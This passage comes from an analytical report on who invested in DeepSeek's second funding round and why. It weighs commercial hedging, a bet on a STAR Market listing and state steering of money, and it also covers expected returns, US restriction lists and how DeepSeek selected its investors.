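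A more modest version of this reply is that the platforms wanted DeepSeek to have enough money to remain independent of ByteDance and Alibaba. That could explain Tencent's investment at most, because only Tencent paid enough for its absence to make a noticeable difference to DeepSeek's funding. The platforms do benefit from DeepSeek's existence. DoNews' *消息称DeepSeek最新一轮融资筹集近千亿元* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes a widely shared chart of a "DeepSeek death zone", where competing models are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's and so struggle to survive. This competition keeps prices down for every company that buys AI services. But Meituan would enjoy those lower prices whether or not it invested, and more companies wanted to invest than DeepSeek would accept.

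#### Protection against higher prices

As with the telecom operators, shares could offset part of the cost if DeepSeek charged more or stopped publishing its models, even if it did its investors no favours. DeepSeek announced price cuts in September, but it has raised prices before, and 宋 attributes part of its revenue growth to those rises.

A customer's stake in DeepSeek fully protects it from a price rise if the stake is at least as large as the customer's share of DeepSeek's sales. At the current rate of sales, Meituan's stake of about 0.5% covers purchases of roughly 33 million yuan a year, and Tencent's stake of about 3.9% from both rounds covers about 260 million. If Tencent's WorkBuddy is DeepSeek's largest customer and buys access rather than running the weights itself, Tencent may well spend more than that, and its shares would offset only part of a price rise.

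巨潮WAVE also considers the opposite case, in which models could become so cheap and interchangeable that most of the profit goes to companies with customers and products. DeepSeek's shares would then do badly, but Meituan, vivo and Geely would have cheap AI for their main businesses. Owning some of DeepSeek therefore makes these companies less dependent on whether model developers or model users end up with the profits. No investor has publicly given this reason, but unlike the other replies, it holds under the exact terms on which DeepSeek sold the shares.

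## The case that the round is a bet on a stock market listing

Nearly everyone on the register may have invested simply because they expected the shares to rise. DeepSeek's shares were hard to get, their price had risen more than 40% between June and August, and by September the press was reporting a plan to list in Shanghai. A buyer who believed in the listing had a reason to invest even without the prospect of battery orders, server rent or an early look at the next model. This motive would also explain why a travel site, an appliance maker and an insurer joined the same deal.

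### The plan for the STAR Market

刘 recalls that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek and that listing wasn't its goal. On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, one of China's largest brokers, to prepare it for a STAR Market listing and wanted to start the process before the end of the year. According to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which relays the report, the listing's size, timetable and target valuation were still undecided, and neither company had commented.

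Before a Chinese company can apply to list on an exchange, it must go through "tutoring", in which a broker checks its accounts and governance and teaches its managers the rules for listed companies. In early September CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek, but the two had not signed a formal tutoring agreement, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). 刘 relays a reported timetable in which DeepSeek would apply at the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

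That is fast but possible. In June the securities regulator proposed opening the STAR Market's fifth listing standard to developers of large AI models (财经网, *智谱冲刺万亿市值又回落*, 2026). Biotech companies had used that standard to list before making a profit. Reviews have also sped up. The robot maker Unitree passed the exchange's listing committee 73 days after the exchange accepted its application, the quickest case of the year, while Guoyi Quantum took 153 days (朱, *科创板块“吸金” 硬科技企业冲刺IPO*, 2026). At those speeds, an application accepted at the start of January would pass between mid-March and early June.

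In late September DeepSeek also appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. Investors could read this as preparation for a listing, but a company that has just raised 100 billion yuan needs a finance chief whether or not it plans to list.

The listing plan is more credible because Liang has his own reason to want it. The investors have no vote, so he could have ignored them if only they had wanted a listing. Reuters' sources said he wanted the proceeds to pay for better share awards for core researchers, whom ByteDance and Xiaomi have been hiring away. Share awards do more to keep staff if the company is listed, because staff can eventually sell the shares.

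### CITIC Securities as adviser and investor

CITIC Securities also bought shares. Its investment subsidiary paid about 8 billion yuan, more than any other financial investor in the round.

CITIC Securities had been examining DeepSeek for weeks before the round closed, so it probably knew more about the company than most of the other new investors did. Its purchase is therefore better evidence than theirs that the price was reasonable. It may also have invested to win or keep the advisory job, but the fee alone would be a poor reason to risk 8 billion yuan. If DeepSeek raised 100 billion yuan in its listing and paid a 1% fee, CITIC Securities would earn at most 1 billion yuan, and a 12.5% fall in the value of its DeepSeek shares would cancel that out.

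The double role is more of a problem for people who buy shares at the listing. They will rely on CITIC Securities to check DeepSeek's accounts and help set the share price, and the broker would gain from a high price.

### Investors that gain only by selling

Financial investors paid about 49 billion yuan, or 47% of Chengyan's money. Besides Monolith and IDG Capital, they include the private equity firms Boyu, CPE Yuanfeng and Loyal Valley, and the venture firms Gaorong, Legend Capital and Shixiang. Such firms' funds must return money to their backers after a fixed number of years, so they need a listing or another buyer. China Life's fund, which paid 5 billion yuan, may be under less pressure, because a life insurer can hold some investments for decades. But none of these investors has batteries to sell to DeepSeek or an app that needs its model, so an expected rise in the share price is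 their obvious commercial reason to invest.

The financial investors that came back, Monolith, Loyal Valley and Shixiang, each more than doubled their June investment after receiving financial information about DeepSeek. Among the industrial investors with the same information, only CATL's side put in more. This is roughly what one would expect if the second round was more attractive as a financial investment than as a way to get closer to DeepSeek. But fund managers invest mostly other people's money and usually earn fees on it, so doubling the investment was a smaller risk for Monolith than it would have been for NetEase.

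### Thirteen listed companies in one fund

Cao Xi founded Monolith in 2021 after leaving Sequoia China, where he had backed the video app Kuaishou. According to 都市快报's *“中国第二好”的投资人 投了DeepSeek* (2026), his firm has also invested in MetaX and in Moonshot AI, one of DeepSeek's competitors. 杨 and 覃 (2026) write in *200亿资本新贵，刚刚拿下知乎15亿* that by September listed companies were queuing up to give him money.

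Monolith's second-round fund is a limited partner in Chengyan, so the fund's own limited partners invest in DeepSeek through two partnerships. 杨 counted 13 listed companies among those limited partners.

| Listed company behind Monolith's fund | Business | Possible business with DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhihu | Question-and-answer site | Use of the model |
| Bilibili | Video site | Use of the model |
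| Perfect World | Games | Use of the model |
| MetaX | AI chips | Sale of chips |
| Litong Electronics | Television parts and rental of AI servers | Rental of servers |
| Mixue | Bubble tea shops | None obvious |
| Zijin Mining | Gold and copper mines | None obvious |

Five of the seven investors that 杨 names could plausibly do business with DeepSeek, so the fund's investors are a less random group than the presence of Mixue, a bubble tea chain, suggests. Mixue and the mining group Zijin are harder to explain except as investors looking for a return. An arm of Zijin also backed one of CATL's funds, so Zijin apparently wanted DeepSeek shares enough to buy them through two managers.

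The backers' own statements give both strategic and financial reasons for investing. Zhihu agreed on 4 September to put 1.5 billion yuan into the fund, about a fifth of the total, for an indirect stake of roughly 0.25% in DeepSeek. 智通财经's *知乎-W(02390)拟出资15亿元认购基金有限合伙权益* (2026) gives Zhihu's stated aim as a better understanding of AI technology, products and business models. 叶 reports that Korrun, the luggage maker that joined Monolith's first-round fund, called its 40 million yuan a purely financial investment with no direct connection to its main business.

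A listed company can have a financial reason to buy a stake in DeepSeek even if its shareholders would normally prefer to pick their own AI investments, because the public can invest in DeepSeek only through companies that own shares in it. Zhihu confirmed its indirect stake on the evening of 23 November, and its shares rose more than 12% the next day, according to 格隆汇's *港股异动丨知乎大涨超12%，间接持股DeepSeek，AI资产价值迎重新定价* (2026). 杨 had named Zhihu as a backer of the fund days earlier, so the confirmation alone seems to have raised the share price. CATL's supposed need for an AI story is the same idea on a larger scale.

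Investing through a fund doesn't prove that a company had only financial motives, though, since some industrial companies could not invest any other way.

### What the shares could return

First-round investors already had a paper gain, equal to DeepSeek's pre-money valuation in the second round divided by its post-money valuation in the first. The first-round valuation is disputed, but Korrun's payment and stake imply about 351 billion yuan, in line with the 350 billion implied by the state AI fund's stake. By-Health's filing gives 325 billion, but that figure is not much use because the filing rounds the stake to 0.04%.

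The register calculation puts the second round's pre-money valuation at 500 billion yuan. Subtracting the money raised from the reported 615.5 billion gives 510 billion. The gain since the first round is 43% to 46%, so the 10 billion yuan Tencent invested in June was worth more than 14 billion. If the first-round valuation was 400 billion, the highest figure reported, the gain would still be at least 25%.

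DeepSeek kept the price at its August level while the round grew to twice its target. If it was still turning investors away, some of them might have paid more, and those it accepted may have got a bargain. But doubling the number of shares on sale also made them less scarce.

Second-round investors need a much larger rise in yuan terms. A listing normally involves selling new shares, which reduces existing investors' percentage stakes. If the new shares make up 10% of the enlarged company, a 1% stake becomes 0.9%. To double their money, investors who bought at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan would then need DeepSeek to be worth 2 × 615.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.37 trillion yuan. At the 605 billion yuan valuation implied by the register, they would need about 1.34 trillion.

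| DeepSeek's value at the time of sale (trillion yuan) | Money back per yuan invested | Yearly return over 2 years | Over 3 years | Over 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | −14% | −10% | −6% |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 1.46 | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.37 | 2.00 | 41% | 26% | 15% |
| 2.05 | 3.00 | 73% | 44% | 25% |

The returns in the two-year column would almost certainly exist only on paper. If DeepSeek applies on schedule, the 36-month rule prevents second-round investors from selling before late 2029, so three years is the realistic minimum. Doubling their money in three years would be an excellent return of 26% a year, and doubling it in five would still be a good return of 15% a year. If new share awards for researchers and the listing together diluted investors by 15%, DeepSeek would have to be worth 1.45 trillion yuan for them to double their money.

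### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their share prices since then show why someone would want to invest in a model developer before it lists and what can go wrong afterwards.

Zhipu's issue price was HK$116.20 a share. On 22 June its market value briefly reached HK$1.27 trillion, or about 1.1 trillion yuan, according to 科创板日报's *智谱市值突破万亿* (2026). Second-round investors in DeepSeek would double their money if it were worth about a quarter more than that. By 2 July Zhipu's value had fallen to about HK$780 billion, or 680 billion yuan. If DeepSeek were worth that much, the investors would almost exactly break even. 李 (2026) calculated in *千亿解禁压顶* that Zhipu's shares still cost about 15 times their issue price.

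Early investors in Zhipu and MiniMax became free to sell their shares in the second week of July. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, valued the shares about to reach the market at US$11.5 billion. Fear of those sales had already pushed prices down. 财新's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026) reports that both companies' share prices nearly halved in two weeks as the date approached, though Zhipu's then recovered and reached a record high within another ten days.

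The two companies' shares moved in opposite directions when their lock-ups expired. Zhipu rose more than 13% on 8 July. MiniMax fell as much as 20% on 9 July and, according to 财新's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026), was down 18% that afternoon. 第一财经's *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who could sell. About 6% of Zhipu's shares were unlocked, and a state-backed investor held the largest portion. At MiniMax, more than 48% were unlocked, and financial investors held much of that stock. MiniMax had also disappointed the market with a new model in June, so the unlocked shares don't explain its whole decline.

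DeepSeek would fall between the two. After a 10% dilution, Chengyan would own about 15.5% of the company, so its shares could more than double the number available to trade if the public held only the new 10%. The damage would depend on which investors wanted to sell. Tencent or China Mobile might keep its shares to preserve its relationship with DeepSeek. But if every investor joined the round to bet on a listing, the industrial investors would want to sell along with the funds, which would make the bet worse for all of them.

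The comparison also makes the second-round investors' position look better than it is. MiniMax's shares were still about 75% above their issue price during the July fall, so investors who had bought at lower prices before the listing still had a profit. DeepSeek's new shareholders have no such gain to absorb a fall, because they paid a price that valued the company at about 1.7 times MiniMax's peak market value.

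The market was still volatile when the investors' names appeared. Zhipu lost another 10% on the morning of 20 November, the day after the register news, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). Hong Kong technology shares fell generally that morning, and NetEase lost nearly 18%.

Anthropic's listing in the same week was more encouraging, but it valued the company at a much lower multiple of sales than DeepSeek's second round did. Its shares opened at a value of nearly US$1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its sales if Yicai's figure of US$16.8 billion for the third quarter holds for a year. The second round valued DeepSeek at about 90 times its recent annual rate of sales. To be worth 1.37 trillion yuan at Anthropic's multiple, DeepSeek would need sales of about 61 billion yuan a year, nine times as much as now. AI companies have grown that quickly before, but DeepSeek publishes its models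 for free and Liang has shown little interest in maximising revenue. 证券时报 headlined *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, its account of his July meeting with investors, with the question of why DeepSeek doesn't become a "more profitable" company.

### Why some investors stayed out

杨 reports that some potential investors decided to wait after including taxes and other costs in their expected returns.

These costs matter most to investors who use a fund. Suppose the fund charges 2% of the investment each year and keeps a fifth of the profit, which are common terms in private equity. Over five years, an investor pays 110 yuan to buy 100 yuan of DeepSeek shares. If the shares double, the profit is 90 yuan and the manager takes 18 of it. The investor ends up with 182 yuan, a yearly return of 10.6% instead of the 15% they would earn without fees. Chinese corporate income tax at the standard 25% lowers that to about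 8%. If DeepSeek is worth 1 trillion yuan after five years, the return is under 5% even before tax, which is little reward for holding risky shares that can't be sold.

Tencent, Midea and others that invested in Chengyan directly avoid the fund manager's charges. The bet on a listing was therefore better for them than for Mixue or Zhihu, unless Monolith offered its backers unusually good terms.

Second-round investors also had to decide with little information from DeepSeek. An investor who only wants a return would usually insist on detailed accounts, while a company that wants cooperation might care less about them. The thin disclosure is therefore some evidence against a purely financial motive for the industrial investors. But private equity firms still paid 3.5 billion yuan each. Some investors may have relied on Monolith and the other returning investors, who had seen more, or expected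 the exchange to soon force DeepSeek to publish its finances. Others may have feared missing out.

DeepSeek's reasons for enlarging the round should have made buyers more cautious. According to 智东西, The Information reported that DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ends badly. 智东西 mentions the falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares in the same context. Wanting a reserve was sensible, but it means DeepSeek was worried about a bubble when it doubled the number of shares on offer.

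### Why industrial companies got shares

The hope of a profitable listing can explain why Midea or Geely accepted shares, but not why DeepSeek offered so many to industrial companies. Funds wanted more than they received and would have paid the same price. DeepSeek screened its investors, and 杨 reports that it looked for companies that fitted its business.

The amounts are also weak evidence of how much each company wanted to invest. The operator China Telecom, the phone maker vivo, the appliance maker Midea, the delivery company Meituan and the venture firms Gaorong and Legend Capital each paid about 3 billion yuan. Such different investors are unlikely to have settled on the same sum independently, so DeepSeek or its advisers probably offered allocations in standard sizes.

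杨's sources do say that most industrial companies were interested in cooperation, while investors seeking mainly a financial return looked at the valuation and their costs. Executives may find it easier to defend a strategic purchase than a bet on another company's shares, so such accounts probably overstate the importance of cooperation. They are still evidence against a single motive. A company could have both motives, and one that hoped to work with DeepSeek could do so more comfortably if it also expected DeepSeek's shares to double.

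## The case that the state steered money to a national AI company

The Information reported that state investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second round, up from 2% in the first. An increase that large within four months suggests that the government decided to back a national AI company and got its own companies to invest.

Lazarus (2026) made a similar argument in May in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, describing DeepSeek's first outside investment as a cheque from the Chinese government. But the state's fund invested only a tenth as much as Tencent did in that round. The description fits the second round better, although private investors still supplied nearly three-quarters of the money.

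### Which investors make up the 27%

Chinese summaries of The Information's report don't identify which investors it counted as state-owned, but the register allows an estimate. The payments below are calculated from the register, except the national AI fund's, which comes from press reports.

| Investor | Payment (billion yuan) | State owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China Mobile | 8.0 | SASAC, the agency that supervises central state companies outside finance |
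| CITIC Securities | 8.0 | CITIC Group, a state conglomerate and the broker's largest shareholder |
| China Life's fund | 5.0 | Finance ministry |
| China Telecom | 3.0 | SASAC |
| CICC's two vehicles | 2.0 | Central Huijin, a state investment company |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1.0 | National chip fund |
| Total without SMIC | 27.0 (25.6% of the round) | |
| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.7 | Several state shareholders of SMIC |
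| Total with SMIC | 28.7 (27.2% of the round) | |

Including SMIC brings the state investors' total to the published 27%, and 智东西 calls SMIC a state-owned chipmaker. But any other state investor that paid between 1 and 2 billion yuan would also bring the total to 27% after rounding. The Information put technology companies' share of both rounds at about 42%. Their payments come to about 42% with SMIC's fund and 41% without it, which suggests that The Information counted SMIC as a technology company. The June payments are too approximate to settle how SMIC was counted.

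The estimate also depends on what counts as state-owned. CITIC Group owns only about a fifth of CITIC Securities, and excluding CITIC Securities would lower the state's share to between 18% and 20%. But some state money came through funds classified as private. An arm of Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder belongs to a county government in Fujian, provided roughly 0.95 billion yuan of the money for DeepSeek in CATL's Shenyuan fund. Monolith's second-round fund may also contain state money, as its first one did.

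The state's 2% share of the first round is low partly because the total includes Liang's own 20 billion yuan. Excluding his money, the state's share was about 3%, which hardly changes the comparison with the second round. The shift is even clearer among investors that had not taken part in June. They supplied about 64 billion yuan of the second round, and more than two-fifths of that came from state investors.

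However, 27% isn't high by the standards of Chinese venture capital. State bodies have supplied most of the money raised by China's yuan-denominated investment funds in recent years. DeepSeek took unusually little state money in June.

### The national AI fund

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the state investor with the clearest policy purpose. It registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the third phase of the national chip fund, whose money comes from the finance ministry and large state banks. Its two DeepSeek investments add up to about 3% of the 60 billion yuan.

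郭 reports that the fund, unlike the other outside investors, holds its DeepSeek shares directly and kept its vote in the first round. Under Chinese company law, direct shareholders in a company of DeepSeek's type have votes in proportion to their capital, unless the company's articles provide otherwise. Direct shareholders can also read the company's financial reports and ask to inspect its account books. A limited partner in Chengyan doesn't have these rights because Chengyan is the shareholder.

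The fund now owns about 0.39% of DeepSeek, counting its probable second purchase. It may soon lose its right to ask for the account books, because DeepSeek has to become a joint-stock company before it can list, and shareholders in such a company need a 3% stake to ask for them.

Small state holdings have given the government more influence at other companies. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors. Press accounts of the DeepSeek deal mention the national AI fund's vote but no board seat or veto.

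The government can influence DeepSeek without owning any of it. In April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, blocked an American company's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed use of China's security review to undo a cross-border AI deal. A government with that power doesn't need to spend 27 billion yuan on non-voting shares to restrain DeepSeek. If the state did steer the money, it more likely wanted to finance DeepSeek than to control it.

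### What Chinese policy asks of state companies

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its opinions on "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy and public services. The council set targets of more than 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also called for more long-term and "patient" capital for AI and support for open-source development. DeepSeek's long lock-up and open weights fit this policy unusually well.

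SASAC has given more direct instructions to the companies it supervises, which include China Mobile and China Telecom. In February 2025 it told them to make AI a priority in their plans for 2026 to 2030. Its 2017 investment rules require central companies to concentrate on their main businesses and limit their investments in others. The AI instructions make it much easier for a telecom operator to explain how buying shares in a model developer serves its main business.

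State managers also have to worry about being blamed if an investment loses money. In December 2024 SASAC and the NDRC published measures for central companies' venture funds that allow for some failures and require a fund to be judged on its whole portfolio over its life. The measures are meant to encourage early investment in small companies, so they don't directly cover China Mobile's investment in DeepSeek, which was already valued at 500 billion yuan. But they show that the government wants state companies to take more risk.

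These policies mainly direct state companies to develop and use AI, and none calls for buying DeepSeek shares. China Mobile and China Telecom already have their own language models, Jiutian and TeleChat, so buying into an outside developer isn't the obvious way to comply.

SASAC's instructions also don't apply to most of the state money. CITIC Securities, China Life and CICC belong to the state financial system, which SASAC doesn't supervise. They supplied about 15 billion yuan, compared with 11 billion from the two operators. The government has told financial institutions to support technology companies, and its 2023 financial work conference made this the first of five priorities for the sector, but thousands of investments could satisfy such a general instruction.

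### Order, encouragement or ordinary business

The claim that the state steered the money can mean that officials ordered particular companies to invest, or only that policy encouraged them to. State companies might also have invested for the same business reasons as private ones.

#### An order

There is no public evidence that the state ordered companies to invest. The best circumstantial evidence is the timing, since several large state institutions joined the second round together, while the national AI fund was the only state investor in the first. But DeepSeek admitted only a few selected backers to the first round in June, so state companies may have wanted shares then and been unable to get them.

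The state-owned investor's decision to stay out over the partnership structure is evidence against a government order to invest. If the government had told it to take part, someone could have waived its internal rule, or DeepSeek could have sold it shares directly, as it did with the national AI fund. This doesn't rule out orders to others, but it suggests state investors made their own decisions under their own rules. China Unicom, which has the same supervisor as the other two operators, isn't on the register either.

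DeepSeek also didn't need the government's help to find buyers. Non-state investors supplied about 77 billion yuan, more than either of the two reported initial targets, and others still wanted to invest. Governments usually need to order companies to invest only when the investment is unattractive, and these shares were scarce.

Chinese agencies sometimes give private instructions about AI investments. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the NDRC and other agencies told several private technology companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. The press learned of this within weeks. An order to buy DeepSeek shares might also have leaked, because it would have involved several large institutions and one of the most closely watched deals in China. The absence of a leak is only weak evidence against such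 an order, and a state company's chairman can understand what the government wants without receiving one.

#### Encouragement

There is more evidence that the state encouraged these investments. In addition to the published policies, 杨 reports that a large share of the investors took part partly to support Chinese-developed models. 杨 doesn't say how many of them were state-owned, and private companies also have reasons to tell a Chinese newspaper that they support Chinese models. Still, this is the closest available evidence of a policy motive from people involved in the round.

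Policy could have changed these decisions without any official mentioning DeepSeek. After the State Council has asked for patient capital in AI, an executive at a state insurer can much more easily defend losing 5 billion yuan on the country's best-known AI company than on an unknown start-up. That protection from blame also makes it easier to accept the round's limited disclosure and lack of a vote. This would help explain why state institutions made some of the largest investments, but the register doesn't show how much less they would have invested without that protection.

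#### Ordinary business

China Mobile and China Telecom can sell computing power and DeepSeek's models, and they could easily afford the shares. China Mobile earned about 138 billion yuan in 2024, so its 8 billion yuan investment was roughly three weeks' profit. It had also bought into an AI company long before the current policies, paying about 1.4 billion yuan in 2012 for 15% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that now also develops language models.

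The state financial institutions behaved much like private ones. CITIC Securities and Monolith invested similar amounts, and there is no sign that Chengyan charged them different prices. Brokers regularly invest in companies before they go public. CICC invested less than Boyu, so if Boyu's investment needs no political explanation, CICC's doesn't either.

Ordinary business reasons can therefore explain most of the state's purchases, though the government may also have encouraged them. I would expect state companies to buy some of China's most sought-after shares under almost any policy, and probably to buy more under this one.

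### Investors on American restriction lists

Several investors appear on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies", often called the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. The grounds below come from the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (June 2026).

| Company | Payment linked to it (billion yuan) | Pentagon's grounds |
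| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 10.0 | Indirect affiliation with the People's Liberation Army |
| CATL | 10.0, mostly other people's money | Affiliation with SASAC and the industry ministry |
| China Mobile | 8.0 | SASAC owns and controls its parent company |
| China Telecom | 3.0 | SASAC owns and controls its parent company |
| SMIC | 1.7, partly other people's money | Indirect ownership by SASAC |
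| CXMT | Unknown; not on the register | Affiliation with SASAC and the industry ministry |

These companies are linked to about 31% of the round. DeepSeek, GigaDevice, CITIC Securities, CICC and China Life are not on the list.

The Pentagon's list isn't a good reason to count Tencent and CATL as state investors, which would raise the state's share of the round to about 46%. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the list's legal definition covers companies "affiliated with" certain Chinese government bodies as well as those the state owns or controls. Tencent and CATL rejected the label when the Pentagon first listed them in January 2025. The Pentagon's notice supports classifying the two operators as state-owned, but it doesn't show that the government directs Tencent's investments.

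A 1260H listing doesn't stop a company from buying shares in DeepSeek. Its main legal effect is to restrict Pentagon purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and a year later the ban will extend to many goods and services that include those companies' products or services. A separate Treasury list bars Americans from trading the publicly traded securities of companies on it. China Mobile, China Telecom and SMIC have been on that list since 2021, but Tencent and CATL are not on it.

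The lists are also a poor guide to who invested. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in June, and Huawei was already on it, yet none of the four is on DeepSeek's register. Luxshare, an Apple supplier, invested even though it has more American business to lose than China Mobile does.

DeepSeek itself came close to a more damaging restriction, being added to the US Entity List. Suppliers generally need a licence to send American technology to listed companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and CXMT, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would not have banned investment in DeepSeek, but second-round investors accepted the risk that it would make computing equipment harder to buy and so reduce the value of their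 shares.

### Why there is no visible American money

American investors would have had trouble joining even if DeepSeek had invited them. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) describes a rule, in force since January 2025, that bans some American investments in Chinese AI companies and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. Congress has since written these requirements into law and widened them. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing rule applies until then.

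The rule bans some investments and only requires notice of others, depending on the technology, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. For general AI models, the main test is the amount of computing used in training. Investors must notify the Treasury if training used more than 10²³ operations, and they cannot invest if it used more than 10²⁵. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 model from 2024 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On that test alone, an American investor in V3's developer would have had to notify the Treasury but could have gone ahead.

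A model needing about three times as much computing would exceed the limit, and DeepSeek was raising money largely to pay for more computing. Few American investors would want to bet billions that DeepSeek would stay below the limit.

The rule also applies to American money in foreign funds, which matters for venture firms such as IDG Capital that have raised dollars abroad. According to Mondaq's *US law will widen constraints on outbound investments*, an American can still back a foreign fund that promises by contract not to use their money for restricted deals. A fund can also let its American backers opt out of a particular investment. For DeepSeek, the simpler solution was a separate Chinese fund with no American backers. The rule still bars American citizens working at these venture firms from knowingly directing certain deals that they could not make themselves.

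Beijing was also discouraging American investment at the time. Bloomberg Law reported in April that Moonshot AI and others had received such instructions, and The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* adds StepFun and ByteDance. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither account names DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was opening talks with its first outside investors that same month, and the government probably had the same concern about American shareholders in DeepSeek as in Moonshot.

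These restrictions are enough to explain why the register has no American investors, but not why it has none from the Gulf, Singapore or Europe, whom neither set of reported restrictions targets directly. Foreigners have invested in Chinese model developers before, including a Saudi Aramco fund that backed Zhipu in 2024. DeepSeek may have wanted only domestic shareholders to simplify its licences and Shanghai listing, or it may have had enough Chinese money without looking abroad. The restrictions also can't explain why Midea got shares and another Chinese company didn't.

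Foreigners own part of DeepSeek indirectly. Prosus, a Dutch-listed technology investor, owns a little over a fifth of Tencent. Through Tencent's two investments, it has an economic interest of nearly 0.9% in DeepSeek, more than twice the national AI fund's stake. Americans can also buy shares in Tencent, NetEase or Trip.com, because the outbound investment rule generally exempts publicly traded securities.

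## How DeepSeek chose its investors and where their money goes

More companies wanted shares than DeepSeek would accept, so the partner list reflects DeepSeek's choices as well as the investors'. This affects every explanation of the round, because each starts from who is on the list. The explanations differ on whether DeepSeek will spend the money with the companies that supplied it, and whether shareholders get contracts that other companies can't.

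### One company from almost every business

If the investors had all just seen the same bargain, they should be a mix of cash-rich Chinese companies, including several competitors from the same industry. If the government had picked them, DeepSeek should have accepted state investors on terms they could agree to. If DeepSeek chose them, there should be signs that it vetted investors, set fixed terms and deliberately picked companies in different businesses.

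DeepSeek vetted its investors from the start. A venture investor said in 叶's *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (2026) that wanting to invest in DeepSeek didn't guarantee that Liang would take your money. This investor had nearly finished raising a fund and was looking for more industrial links with DeepSeek. Another fund manager offered 500,000 yuan on social media for an introduction, according to 潮新闻's *DeepSeek首轮融资，谁是这场资本盛宴的座上宾？* (2026).

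In the second round, DeepSeek wanted investors that could offer business ties, and it reviewed the names of backers that fund managers submitted. According to 杨, several managers hoped to bring the same backer into their funds, but DeepSeek rejected it after seeing the list. If DeepSeek checked every fund this way, it also approved the bubble tea chain Mixue, so it can't have required a close business fit from everyone.

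A large investment doesn't seem to have been a strict requirement either. 潮新闻 relays a report that the first round required at least 5 billion yuan from each investor, but seven of the nine reported outside investors paid less. Either the report was wrong or DeepSeek made exceptions for investors it wanted.

DeepSeek was also willing to risk annoying its investors, which suggests that it didn't depend on any particular one. *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company told them only by word of mouth when it suspended the second round after the July leak.

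The register may be the clearest sign that DeepSeek selected its investors. It has one battery maker, one phone maker, one appliance maker, one carmaker, one food delivery company and one travel site. The main exceptions are the two telecom operators, and Tencent and NetEase, which compete in games but had priority because they invested in June. Other competitors invested through Monolith's fund, including Perfect World, which makes games as NetEase does, and Zhihu, which competes with Xiaohongshu for people looking for advice.

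This pattern doesn't prove that DeepSeek limited each industry to one direct investor, because some competitors may not have applied. Alibaba denied in the spring that it wanted to invest. Xiaomi develops its own models and has been hiring DeepSeek's researchers, so perhaps neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek wanted a deal. Nobody has published a list of the companies DeepSeek turned away.

DeepSeek had reason to want investors from several industries, because it would get a potential partner in each without relying heavily on any one. A computing executive in Hangzhou told 叶 that CATL probably got into the first round because DeepSeek would later need solar power and energy storage. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, DeepSeek may have wanted a supplier at least as much as CATL wanted a customer, which is the usual explanation for CATL's investment.

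### Why the mix of industries proves little about motives

Suppose 80 funds and 20 industrial companies apply for 28 places. If DeepSeek picked at random, it would get about 22 funds and six industrial companies. If it preferred business partners, it might take 15 industrial companies and 13 funds. Industrial companies would then be more than half of the investors, although they were only a fifth of the applicants.

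The second round did end with 15 industrial groups and 13 financial ones, but the number of applicants in the example is invented, and the real one isn't public. We can't judge from the final list how enthusiastic each industry was, because DeepSeek's preferences could have produced the same mix even if funds were much keener to invest than carmakers or phone makers.

DeepSeek could choose a varied group of investors from the companies willing to buy, which partly explains why such different companies invested. A battery maker, a travel site and an appliance company could each have had its own reason for investing, without all being drawn by the same strategic idea.

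DeepSeek's choice of investors can't explain why those investors were willing to buy. Geely had to decide that its shares were worth 1 billion yuan, and the people behind CATL's funds had to decide that theirs were worth 10 billion. The variety of investors also shows that companies in many industries wanted shares, since DeepSeek could choose only among companies that were willing to invest.

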